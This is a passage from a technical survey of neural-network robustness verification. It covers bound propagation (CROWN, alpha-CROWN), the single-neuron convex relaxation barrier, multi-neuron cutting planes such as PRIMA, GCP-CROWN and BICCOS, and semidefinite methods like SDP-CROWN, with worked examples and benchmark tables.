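Interval bounds can also guide a verifier's search without being used in its proofs, so loose intervals can slow the search but can't make a proof wrong. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) bounds the probability that a network's output meets a condition when its input is random. The verifier repeatedly cuts the input region in two and bounds the network on each part with CROWN or α-CROWN. To choose where to cut, it can try every input dimension, bound both halves with IBP and pick the dimension that brings a half closest to a decision. Each choice takes two IBP runs per dimension, or 6,144 for a fully perturbed CIFAR-10 image,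 so this rule is better suited to problems with few inputs.

The final table compares the costs for a network with m layers of n neurons each, n₀ varying inputs and c margins, where ρ is the share of neurons that IBP leaves unstable. The costs are for dense storage and omit constant factors.

| Scheme | Time | Entries in the largest coefficient matrix | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | mn² | None | Networks trained for tight intervals |
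| CROWN-IBP | cmn² | cn | The same networks, when IBP narrowly fails |
| LBP | n₀mn² | n₀n | Few varying inputs |
| CROWN-LBP | (n₀ + c)mn² | n₀n or cn, whichever is larger | Few varying inputs, with tighter margins than LBP |
| Relaxed-CROWN-v, v ≥ 2 | (vn + n₀)mn² | n² or n₀n, whichever is larger | Deep networks where time is the main limit |
| IBP first, then CROWN (Luna) | ρm²n³ | ρn² | Networks with many stable neurons |
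| CROWN | m²n³ | n² | Networks small enough for full backward passes |

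## Optimised slopes and the limit of one-neuron relaxations

A fixed rule for the lower slopes can work well on one network and fail on another, so α-CROWN tunes the slopes to each problem. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed this as a faster replacement for the linear programs that many verifiers then used. With the best slopes, α-CROWN's bound equals that of a linear program that encloses each ReLU in the smallest possible convex set. That bound is still too loose on many networks, and no method that relaxes neurons one at a time can improve on it.

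### Gradient ascent on the slopes

For a given set of slopes α, CROWN's lower bound on a margin is

L(α) = g·x₀ + k − ε‖g‖,

where g and k both depend on α. Every slope between 0 and 1 keeps the bound sound, so α-CROWN can search freely for the largest value. It starts from a quick rule such as the adaptive one and runs the backward pass. It then computes the gradient of L with respect to the slopes, takes a small step uphill and moves any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end. After any number of repetitions, the best bound so far is a valid result.

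Let x* be the image in the perturbation set that minimises the linear bound. In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative of L with respect to the slope of an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient Aⱼ is Aⱼzⱼ(x*), where zⱼ(x*) is the neuron's pre-activation at x*. A steeper line raises the bound if this pre-activation is positive, and a flatter line raises it if the pre-activation is negative. Neurons with negative coefficients use their upper lines, which have no free slope.

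In the two-neuron network, slopes α₁ and α₂ give

y ≥ (α₁ + α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ ≥ −2·max(α₁, α₂).

The adaptive rule starts both slopes at 1, which gives a bound of −2. Gradient ascent then lowers both slopes to 0, which raises the bound to the true minimum of 0.

The best slopes depend on the quantity to be bounded. The true minimum of y − 2x₁ is also 0, because each ReLU output is at least as large as its input. If both neurons have slope α, the two bounds are

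y ≥ −2α  and  y − 2x₁ ≥ −2(1 − α).

Slopes of 0 make the first bound exact and give −2 for the second, while slopes of 1 do the reverse. Both bounds are exact if each quantity has its own set of slopes.

Hidden neurons benefit from separate slopes for the same reason. In a network of L layers with d neurons each, this requires on the order of L²d² slopes, which Wang and colleagues considered too many to optimise efficiently. They instead share one set among all the neurons in a layer, which reduces the number to the order of L²d.

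### The triangle program

CROWN's lower line is a compromise between two valid bounds, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. A linear program can use both at once. Its variables are the pixels and the values z and a before and after every ReLU, and it minimises the margin subject to

- x lies in the perturbation set, an ℓ∞ ball,
- z = Wa′ + b in every layer, where a′ is the previous layer's output,
- a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for every unstable neuron.

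For stable neurons, a equals z or 0. For an unstable neuron, the permitted pairs (z, a) form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Any real run of the network satisfies every constraint, so the minimum of the program is a sound lower bound on the margin.

The slopes of α-CROWN correspond to variables in the dual of this program. The dual gives each constraint a nonnegative multiplier. Suppose the margin contains the term Aa with A positive. Multiplying a ≥ z by Aα and a ≥ 0 by A(1 − α) and adding the results gives

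Aa ≥ Aαz,

which is CROWN's lower line with slope α. The slope is therefore the share of A that goes to the constraint a ≥ z. If A is negative, all of it goes to the upper edge of the triangle. Each backward pass evaluates one solution of the dual, and gradient ascent looks for the best one.

The dual and the triangle program have the same optimal value, so α-CROWN matches the program exactly if both use the same intermediate bounds and α-CROWN finds the best slopes for the margin being bounded. Gradient ascent doesn't guarantee the best slopes, so in practice the bound may be slightly looser. But α-CROWN runs on a GPU and, according to Xu and colleagues, is 10 to 100 times faster than solving the program. Once branch and bound has fixed the signs of some neurons, an exact match also requires extra multipliers, which β-CROWN adds.

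### When α-CROWN beats the program

α-CROWN can do better than a triangle program whose intermediate bounds are fixed and loose. Add a neuron z₃ = y + 0.5 to the two-neuron network, and let the output be f = ReLU(z₃) − y. Since y is never negative, z₃ is always active and f is always 0.5. But the adaptive rule bounds y by [−2, 3], which puts z₃ in [−1.5, 3.5] and makes it appear unstable. Its upper line is then 0.7(z₃ + 1.5), so

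f ≤ 1.4 − 0.3y.

| Method | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|
| CROWN, adaptive rule throughout | 2.0 |
| α-CROWN, tuning only the last pass | 1.4 |
| Triangle program with the same interval for z₃ | 1.4 |
| α-CROWN, also tuning the pass that bounds z₃ | 0.5 |
| Exact | 0.5 |

Tuning the last pass improves the lower bound on y from −2 to 0, but the upper line for z₃ doesn't change. Tuning the earlier pass narrows the interval for z₃ to [0.5, 3.5], so the neuron is stable and needs no relaxation. The final bound depends on the intermediate bounds, which depend on the earlier slopes, so α-CROWN can tune both passes together by following the gradient through all these steps. A linear program can't treat l and u as variables, because its constraints would then contain products of variables.

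This advantage comes from narrower intervals, not from a tighter relaxation. A verifier that first solved two triangle programs for z₃, one for each end of its interval, would also find [0.5, 3.5] and the exact answer. Narrower intervals always shrink the triangles, so solving two programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, gives bounds at least as tight as any that α-CROWN can reach. In an example from Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN's bound started well below that of a program with fixed intervals but soon rose above it. A program built from the optimised intervals then gave a slightly tighter bound than α-CROWN.

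Under auto_LiRPA's default setting, which keeps the intermediate bounds fixed, α-CROWN can match the program with the same intervals but not beat it.

### Slopes for other activation functions

The ReLU is unusually easy to tune because its valid lower lines are known in advance. Many newer networks use smooth functions such as GELU, a common choice in language models and vision transformers, and developers have had to work out adjustable lines for each function by hand. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give a general method called SLiR. For any slope m, it computes the offset

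b(m) = max over z in [l, u] of f(z) − mz,

which makes mz + b(m) the lowest line of that slope above f. The minimum in place of the maximum gives a lower line. Every slope is therefore sound, and gradient ascent can adjust it as in α-CROWN.

For some functions the maximum has a closed form, because it occurs either at an end of the interval or where the derivative of f equals m. For tanh on [−1, 1] with m = 0.5, the derivative equals m at z = ±0.881. The largest value of tanh(z) − 0.5z is 0.266, at z = 0.881, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.266. If no closed form exists, SLiR encloses the function once between two piecewise linear functions and optimises over those, which takes much less time than checking soundness again after every step.

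Some slopes are never worth using, because another line is closer to the function across the whole interval. SLiR therefore restricts the slopes to those of the function's convex hull, the smallest convex set containing its graph. For the upper line of tanh on [−1, 1], this range is about 0.42 to 0.82. The hull of an unstable ReLU has lower edges with slopes 0 and 1 but only one upper edge, so α-CROWN tunes only the lower slope.

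Kern and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on 100 images per dataset, with ε = 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. The table shows how many images resisted a PGD attack and how many each method then verified.

| Activation | MNIST: resisted PGD | α-CROWN | SLiR | CIFAR-10: resisted PGD | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 75 | 60 | 14 | 21 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 | 61 | 5 | 23 |
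| Mish | 92 | 6 | 66 | 60 | 1 | 20 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 9 | 86 | 56 | 0 | 0 |

SLiR's lead over α-CROWN is largest on activation functions for which α-CROWN lacks good lines. α-CROWN has a custom relaxation for GELU, but it breaks Mish into many elementary operations and relaxes each one, which in effect makes the network deeper. On fully connected networks with sigmoid and tanh, the numbers of images the two methods verified differed by at most one. Most of SLiR's lead came from its starting lines, which minimise the area between the upper and lower line. On MNIST, it verified 72, 76, 63 and 81 images on the four networks before optimising any slopes for the output. On CIFAR-10, most of the images that resisted the attack remained unverified even with optimised slopes.

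### The convex relaxation barrier

Optimising slopes can't tighten the upper bound on y in the two-neuron network. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both pre-activations equal 1. The upper edge of each triangle, z/2 + 1, allows an output of 1.5 there, so the triangle program permits y = 3. CROWN proves that y can't exceed 3 in the program, so the program's maximum is exactly 3, while the network's true maximum is 2. The intervals [−2, 2] are exact and the upper edges have no adjustable slope, so neither tighter intermediate bounds nor better lower slopes would help.

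Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that this limit applies to every verifier that replaces each activation function separately by a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound, valid on the box given by the intermediate bounds. These verifiers include CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin, IBP and the dual method of Wong and Kolter. For ReLU networks, the triangle is the tightest such relaxation.

Salman and colleagues proved that taking the dual of the original problem, with its exact ReLUs, rather than of the relaxed one gives the same bound as the tightest relaxation in the family. It therefore doesn't avoid the limit, as some researchers had hoped it would. The result covers activations such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and max pooling with windows that don't overlap. It doesn't cover relaxations that treat several neurons jointly, semidefinite programs, branch and bound, or methods that bound how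 fast the output can change.

To measure the limit, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle program for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then for every margin. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. They compared the results with those of Wong and Kolter's fast method with heuristic slopes and an exact solver limited to one hour. The table gives results for MNIST classifiers with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The true error is the share of images that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example, and the last two columns show verified errors.

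| Training | ε | True error, from the exact solver | Triangle program | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

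On the normally trained network at ε = 0.02, the triangle program proved robustness for about an additional 9 per cent of the images compared with the fast method. The exact solver proved it for at least another 13 per cent. The program therefore removed at most 40 per cent of the fast method's excess error on this network, and at most 26 per cent on the adversarially trained one. These gains are useful, but α-CROWN cannot exceed them on these networks, however long it runs. When training had used Wong and Kolter's bounds, the program came within 3 percentage points of the true error.

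A second experiment measured the largest ε that each method could certify on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, PGD found adversarial examples only at 1.5 to 5 times the certified ε. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. PGD can miss the smallest successful perturbation, so these factors may overstate the looseness.

### Could a different network avoid the limit?

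The barrier experiments measured particular networks, but different networks can compute the same function and have different bounds. For example, x + ReLU(−x) equals ReLU(x), but with a lower slope of 1, CROWN's lower bound is 0 for the first expression and x for the second. Perhaps every function has some network on which a simple relaxation is exact.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies this question for continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. The paper calls an analysis precise if it finds the exact output range for every input box. The table shows whether every function of a given kind has a finite ReLU network with a precise analysis.

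| Relaxation | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any | Several inputs, convex and monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No | No |
| CROWN, with all lower slopes 0 or all 1 | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |

IBP can be exact for a function that only rises, because a network can build the function from ramps that each rise once and then stay flat. All the ramps are lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so adding their ranges gives the exact range of the sum. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, which falls and then rises. On [−1, 1], IBP adds two ranges of [0, 1] and gets [0, 2] instead of the true [0, 1]. According to Baader and colleagues, Matthew Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022 that no ReLU network of any size for |x| has a precise IBP analysis. The triangle relaxation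 is exact on this network, because the two upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1.

With two inputs, even the triangle fails on max(x, y). The obvious network is y + ReLU(x − y). On the box where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its upper bound is

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. The failure is surprising because max never decreases when an input grows, so evaluating it at the upper corner of a box gives the exact maximum.

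Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for max avoids this. Such a network divides the plane into finitely many regions, so some point on the diagonal x = y has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. Within that neighbourhood, they collapse the network, layer by layer, into the form

b + vx + wy + c·ReLU(x − y)

without making the triangle bounds any looser. The only network of this form that computes max is y + ReLU(x − y), which is imprecise on every box centred on the diagonal. The original network must therefore be imprecise there too. The theorem applies to networks that build max from ReLUs. A verifier that treats max as a single operation and uses its convex hull gets the exact maximum of 1 on the same box.

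These theorems rule out exact bounds on every box, but a verifier usually needs less than that. On a square box of side s around the diagonal, the error of y + ReLU(x − y) is s/2, and the box in the proof can be very small. An earlier theorem, from 2020, shows that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any chosen tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose IBP bounds are within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box. Such a network may be very large, and training may not find it. But the theorem means that loose bounds on today's classifiers are not an unavoidable property of the functions they compute.

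Relaxing several neurons together makes it possible to bound max exactly, but it doesn't make every network easy to verify. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that for every continuous piecewise linear function, such a relaxation can exactly bound some network that computes it. The paper also proves that even the strongest layer-by-layer version is inexact on some other ReLU networks.

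## Constraints that tie neurons together

A relaxation can get past the single-neuron limit if it constrains several neurons at once. In the two-neuron network, write a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂). The triangles allow a₁ and a₂ to be 1.5 each when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which produces the upper bound of 3 on y. One extra constraint rules this out:

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

The constraint holds for every permitted input. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the left side equals (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2. The sum |z₁| + |z₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it is at most 2. The right side of the constraint equals x₁ + 1, so y is at most 2, which is the exact maximum.

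Adding the two separate upper lines gives the same inequality with a constant of 2 instead of 1. The joint constraint is tighter because it takes into account which pairs (z₁, z₂) can occur. These pairs fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), while the intervals allow the whole square around it. The joint constraint is false at the square's corner z₁ = z₂ = 2, so a verifier can't find it from the intervals alone. The verifier also needs a fast way to use such a constraint.

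### Convex hulls over small groups

The tightest convex relaxation of a whole layer is the convex hull of all its possible pairs of pre-activations and outputs, but the time to compute it grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) instead computes approximate hulls for small groups of neurons, typically three to five. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 166 million groups of three, so PRIMA divides the layer into smaller sets and selects groups with limited overlap within each set.

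For each group, PRIMA first uses a fast verifier to bound every combination of the pre-activations with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 constraints for k neurons, or 8 for two, 26 for three and 242 for five. In the two-neuron network, the bounds on z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ are both [−2, 2], and they describe the diamond exactly.

PRIMA then splits this region along the lines where a pre-activation is zero. Every ReLU is linear within each piece, so PRIMA can attach the exact outputs and take the convex hull of the pieces. The diamond splits into four triangles that meet at the origin. The quantity a₁ + a₂ − (z₁ + z₂)/2 is 1 at each corner of the diamond and 0 at the origin. It is linear on each triangle, so it is at most 1 throughout the diamond, and this bound is the joint constraint.

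Computing the hulls takes the most work. The standard exact algorithm adds constraints one at a time, and each addition can square the number of corners. PRIMA adds them in a single batch, which may miss some corners of an intermediate shape but still gives a sound enclosure of the hull. It also introduces the outputs one by one to keep the dimension low. The worst-case time grows with the fourth power of the number of constraints, so going from groups of three to groups of five multiplies that factor by about 7,500.

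Finally, PRIMA adds the constraints from all the groups to a linear program like the triangle program. The program has no extra variables, but a general solver still has to solve it. Müller and colleagues reported that PRIMA verified up to 14 per cent more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30 per cent more on sigmoid networks and 34 per cent more on tanh networks. It also verified an autonomous-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

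### Joint constraints for a few neurons

Most groups of neurons may contribute little to the final bound, so in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) build joint constraints for only two or three neurons per round. They added the method to Marabou, a verifier that combines logical search with bound tightening.

Each round starts with DeepPoly's bounds. The method scores every unstable neuron by estimating how the output's range would look with that neuron fixed in each of its linear pieces. It picks the layer with the highest total score and takes the top two or three neurons from it. For these neurons, it considers constraints of the form

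Σ eⱼ(aⱼ − mⱼzⱼ) ≤ d,

where mⱼ is the slope of the neuron's upper or lower line and each eⱼ is −1, 0 or 1. At least two of the eⱼ must be nonzero, which leaves 4 sign patterns for two neurons and 20 for three. Using both sets of slopes doubles the number of constraints.

To find d, the method bounds the left side once for each combination of active and inactive neurons and keeps the loosest bound. For the two-neuron network with e₁ = e₂ = 1 and slopes of 1/2, the left side is x₁ if both neurons are active, −x₁ if neither is, and x₂ or −x₂ if only one is. All of these are at most 1, so d = 1, which gives the joint constraint again. Linear programs then use the new constraints to tighten the bounds of neurons throughout the network.

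Shmuel and Katz tested this on 344 robustness problems for small, fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per problem. A problem counts as solved if the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample.

| First bounding step in Marabou | Problems solved | Mean time per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints for selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
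| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The gain was largest on an 8 × 100 network with leaky ReLUs at ε = 0.02, where selective constraints raised the number of problems solved from 33 to 98 out of 100. On easy problems, DeepPoly alone was often faster. The tests used the joint constraints only before Marabou began splitting the problem, because recomputing them for every subproblem would have taken too long.

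### Cutting planes in the backward pass

Both methods above pass their constraints to a linear programming solver, which is slower than a backward pass on a GPU. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use arbitrary linear constraints inside the backward pass. Its method, GCP-CROWN, is part of α,β-CROWN.

It starts from an exact description of each unstable ReLU with a switch s, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

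a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ us,  a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the result is the triangle relaxation again. In the two-neuron network, the false solution with both outputs at 1.5 has both switches at 0.75. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that excludes such fractional solutions but keeps every solution whose switches are all 0 or 1. A cut can combine pre-activations, outputs and switches from any layers, which a layer-by-layer relaxation cannot do.

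Each cut has the form C ≤ d, where C is a linear expression, and GCP-CROWN gives it one multiplier β ≥ 0. The term β(C − d) is never positive, so adding it to the margin never raises the margin, and any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. At each layer, the backward pass adds β times the cut's coefficients for that layer to its own coefficients. Gradient ascent can then tune β together with the slopes.

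To prove y < 2.5 in the two-neuron network, take the margin f = 2.5 − a₁ − a₂ and add the joint constraint with multiplier β. For β between 0 and 1, the remaining coefficient of each output is −(1 − β), so CROWN uses the upper lines and gets

f ≥ 0.5 + β − x₁ ≥ β − 0.5.

Without the cut, the bound is −0.5 and verification fails. At β = 1, the outputs cancel before CROWN has to relax them, so the bound is 0.5, which is exact.

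Each cut adds one adjustable number per bound. Its coefficients also take up memory, and storing all of them for 1,000 cuts over a layer of 65,536 neurons would take about 0.8 gigabytes. Finding good cuts is harder. GCP-CROWN gets them from a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver runs on the CPU with its own splitting turned off, while the GPU splits the problem and bounds the cases. Zhang and colleagues reported that GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, averaging under 5 seconds each. On the harder oval21 set, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

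### Cuts from solved subproblems

On large networks, a mixed-integer solver may find no cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take them from the verifier's own search instead. Their method is called BICCOS. When the verifier proves the property with certain neurons fixed as active or inactive, no counterexample can have that combination. If P is the set of neurons fixed as active and N the set fixed as inactive, the corresponding cut is

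Σ_P s − Σ_N s ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P.

In the two-neuron network, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2 when both neurons are active, which proves y < 2.5 in that case. The verifier can therefore add the cut s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1, which rules out both neurons being active. Since neuron i's output is at most 2sᵢ, the relaxed program gives y ≤ 2(s₁ + s₂) ≤ 2, so this cut alone proves the claim. The cut excludes some real inputs, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but the verifier has already shown that none of them is a counterexample.

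Such a cut is usually useless in the search that produced it, because the other branches already fix at least one of its neurons in the opposite state. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut, since a cut with fewer neurons excludes more combinations of neuron states. It removes neurons that contributed little to the proof, checks that the bound is still positive, and repeats until the proof fails. BICCOS also runs several shallow searches with different splits before the main one, because a cut from one search is valid in all the others.

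Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They took PRIMA's results from the GCP-CROWN paper and ran the other verifiers themselves, with a limit of 200 seconds per problem. β-CROWN splits the problem but uses no joint constraints. The table gives verified accuracy and mean time.

| Network | PRIMA | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
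|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 44.5% (136 s) | 71.0% (3.5 s) | 70.5% (7.3 s) | 75.5% (13 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 41.5% (4.8 s) | 45.5% (5.2 s) | 48.5% (4.8 s) | 49.0% (8.9 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 37.5% (34 s) | 42.5% (4.8 s) | 47.5% (9.7 s) | 48.5% (10 s) | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 38.0% (344 s) | 47.5% (6.4 s) | 49.0% (10 s) | 54.5% (18 s) | 65.0% |

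β-CROWN beat PRIMA on all of these networks, so fast splitting with single-neuron relaxations was worth more than joint constraints in a linear program. Joint constraints did help once the GPU could use them, with BICCOS verifying 3.5 to 7 percentage points more images than β-CROWN.

BICCOS was also tested on larger networks, with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, that classify images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 colour photographs in 200 classes. Out of 200 problems for each dataset, β-CROWN verified 119 on CIFAR-100 and 135 on Tiny ImageNet, while BICCOS verified 125 and 140. Adding cuts from the mixed-integer solver didn't help, with 119 and 134 verified. Attacks ruled out all but 168 of the CIFAR-100 problems and 157 of the Tiny ImageNet problems, so BICCOS closed only a small part of the gap on CIFAR-100. On 30 problems from a benchmark of smaller networks, the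 solver's cuts raised the number verified from 20 to 25, compared with 22 for the basic version of BICCOS and 26 for both kinds of cuts combined.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Linear constraints describe an ℓ2 ball poorly, because its surface is curved. Semidefinite relaxations can represent it through products of variables. The ReLU has an exact description of this kind:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a(a − z) = 0.

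The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable, which makes the last condition linear. It arranges the new variables in a matrix M, whose entry in row i and column j stands for the product vᵢvⱼ, where the vector v contains the number 1 and the values of the neurons. For a real run of the network, M has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀMw ≥ 0 for every vector w. Dropping the rank condition leaves a convex problem that still links every neuron to every other. The ball constraint ‖x − x₀‖² ≤ ρ² is also linear in the products, so the relaxation can keep the ball instead of replacing it with a box.

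With this matrix, a layer of n neurons needs about n² variables, and solving takes time roughly proportional to n³. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware. In the paper's experiments, a full semidefinite verifier finished on only one of nine networks, a small fully connected MNIST classifier. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, it verified 53 per cent of the images, taking about 0.3 hours per image. α-CROWN verified 1.5 per cent, and the triangle program with the tightest available intermediate bounds verified 9 per cent.

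The 53 per cent may be too high. PGD left 54 per cent of the images correctly classified in that paper, but only 50.5 per cent in the 2026 experiments of Chiu and colleagues, who describe their network and settings as the same. Either the two tests differ in some detail or some of the semidefinite proofs are wrong, perhaps because of numerical error.

### One extra number per layer

SDP-CROWN uses the ball constraint in the backward pass without needing the large matrix. When the pass reaches a ReLU layer with coefficients c, α-CROWN finds slopes g and a constant h such that c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h for every z in the box of pre-activations. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but computes a new constant, for which the inequality only has to hold on a ball of radius ρ centred at ẑ.

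The published proof uses the dual of a semidefinite program, but a more elementary argument gives the same formula. For any λ > 0 and any z in the ball,

c·ReLU(z) − g·z ≥ c·ReLU(z) − g·z + (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²),

because the added term is never positive. The right side is a sum of functions of one neuron each, so each can be minimised separately. Adding up the minima gives

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],  where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

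Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so gradient ascent can tune λ together with the slopes. Each layer needs only one λ, compared with the n² variables of a full semidefinite relaxation.

If the ball is centred on zero, the best λ gives h = −ρ‖φ‖₂, where ‖φ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of φ. CROWN's constant is −ρ‖φ‖₁, where ‖φ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of φ's entries and can be up to √n times as large as ‖φ‖₂. In the earlier example of 3,072 ReLUs whose inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, every φᵢ is −1/2. CROWN's constant contributes 1,536 to its upper bound of 1,564. SDP-CROWN's constant contributes about 28, which lowers the bound to 55, the true maximum. Chiu and colleagues proved that SDP-CROWN's constant is exact for any single ReLU layer on a ball centred on zero. For other centres and deeper networks, they rely on experiments.

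SDP-CROWN also needs a ball for each deeper layer. It calculates the radius by multiplying the previous ball's radius by the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a distance. If these factors are large, the balls soon become too big to be useful, so the 2025 experiments used networks retrained to keep the factors small.

The largest of these networks classifies CIFAR-10 images and has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The ℓ2 radius was 8/255. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over all 3,072 brightness values, would change each by about a seventh of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

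| Method | Verified accuracy | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN | 5% | 289 s |
| GCP-CROWN | 6% | 286 s |
| Product of the layers' stretch factors | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total, to compute the factors |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
| Upper limit from PGD | 72.5% | |

Cuts helped little here, even though the mixed-integer solver used the ℓ2 ball when generating them. In the 2025 paper's measurements, SDP-CROWN took up to about three times as long as α-CROWN, although the paper calls the overhead negligible.

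### Keeping the tilt of the ellipsoid

A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted relative to the axes. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which can be much larger. For example, let z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂, with the inputs in a disc of radius 1. The difference z₁ − z₂ = 0.2x₂ is at most 0.2, so the two neurons' values form a thin ellipse along the diagonal. SDP-CROWN's rule encloses it in a circle of radius 1.41, which permits a difference of 2, ten times the true maximum.

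The affine-image method that Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2026 keeps the relation z = Wx + b as a constraint, with x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. For an ℓ2 ball of images, this describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. The difficulty is that the semidefinite form requires a number σ at least as large as every eigenvalue of

M = D Wᵀ Λ W D,

where D contains the ellipsoid's semi-axes and Λ contains one multiplier per neuron. Computing with this matrix directly would bring back the cost of a full semidefinite program. SDP-CROWN in effect bounds the eigenvalues by the largest multiplier times the square of the stretch factor of WD, which ignores most of the structure of W. The new method uses the row sums of M:

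σ ≥ Mᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|  for every row i.

For any positive scaling numbers l, Gershgorin's theorem guarantees that no eigenvalue exceeds the largest of these sums, so gradient ascent can use any positive l. In a convolutional layer, two inputs have a nonzero entry in M only if some filter window contains both. With 3-by-3 filters, each input has nonzero entries only with inputs in the 5-by-5 neighbourhood around it, so a GPU can compute the sums without storing the full matrix.

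The method also tunes the slopes g directly instead of taking them from α-CROWN. For a layer with m neurons and n inputs, each bound has about 3m + n adjustable numbers, compared with SDP-CROWN's one extra number. This count still grows linearly with layer size.

The table gives verified accuracy and mean time under ℓ2 perturbations. The first three networks were trained to have small stretch factors, and the last three were not.

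| Network | Radius | Resisted PGD | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.0 | 50.5% | 40.5% (58 s) | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 49.5% (8.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 3% (143 s) | 49.5% (9.0 s) | 52.5% (6.7 s) | 58% (11 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 6% (140 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14 s) |
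| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98% | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5% | 25% (104 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 13.5% (116 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |

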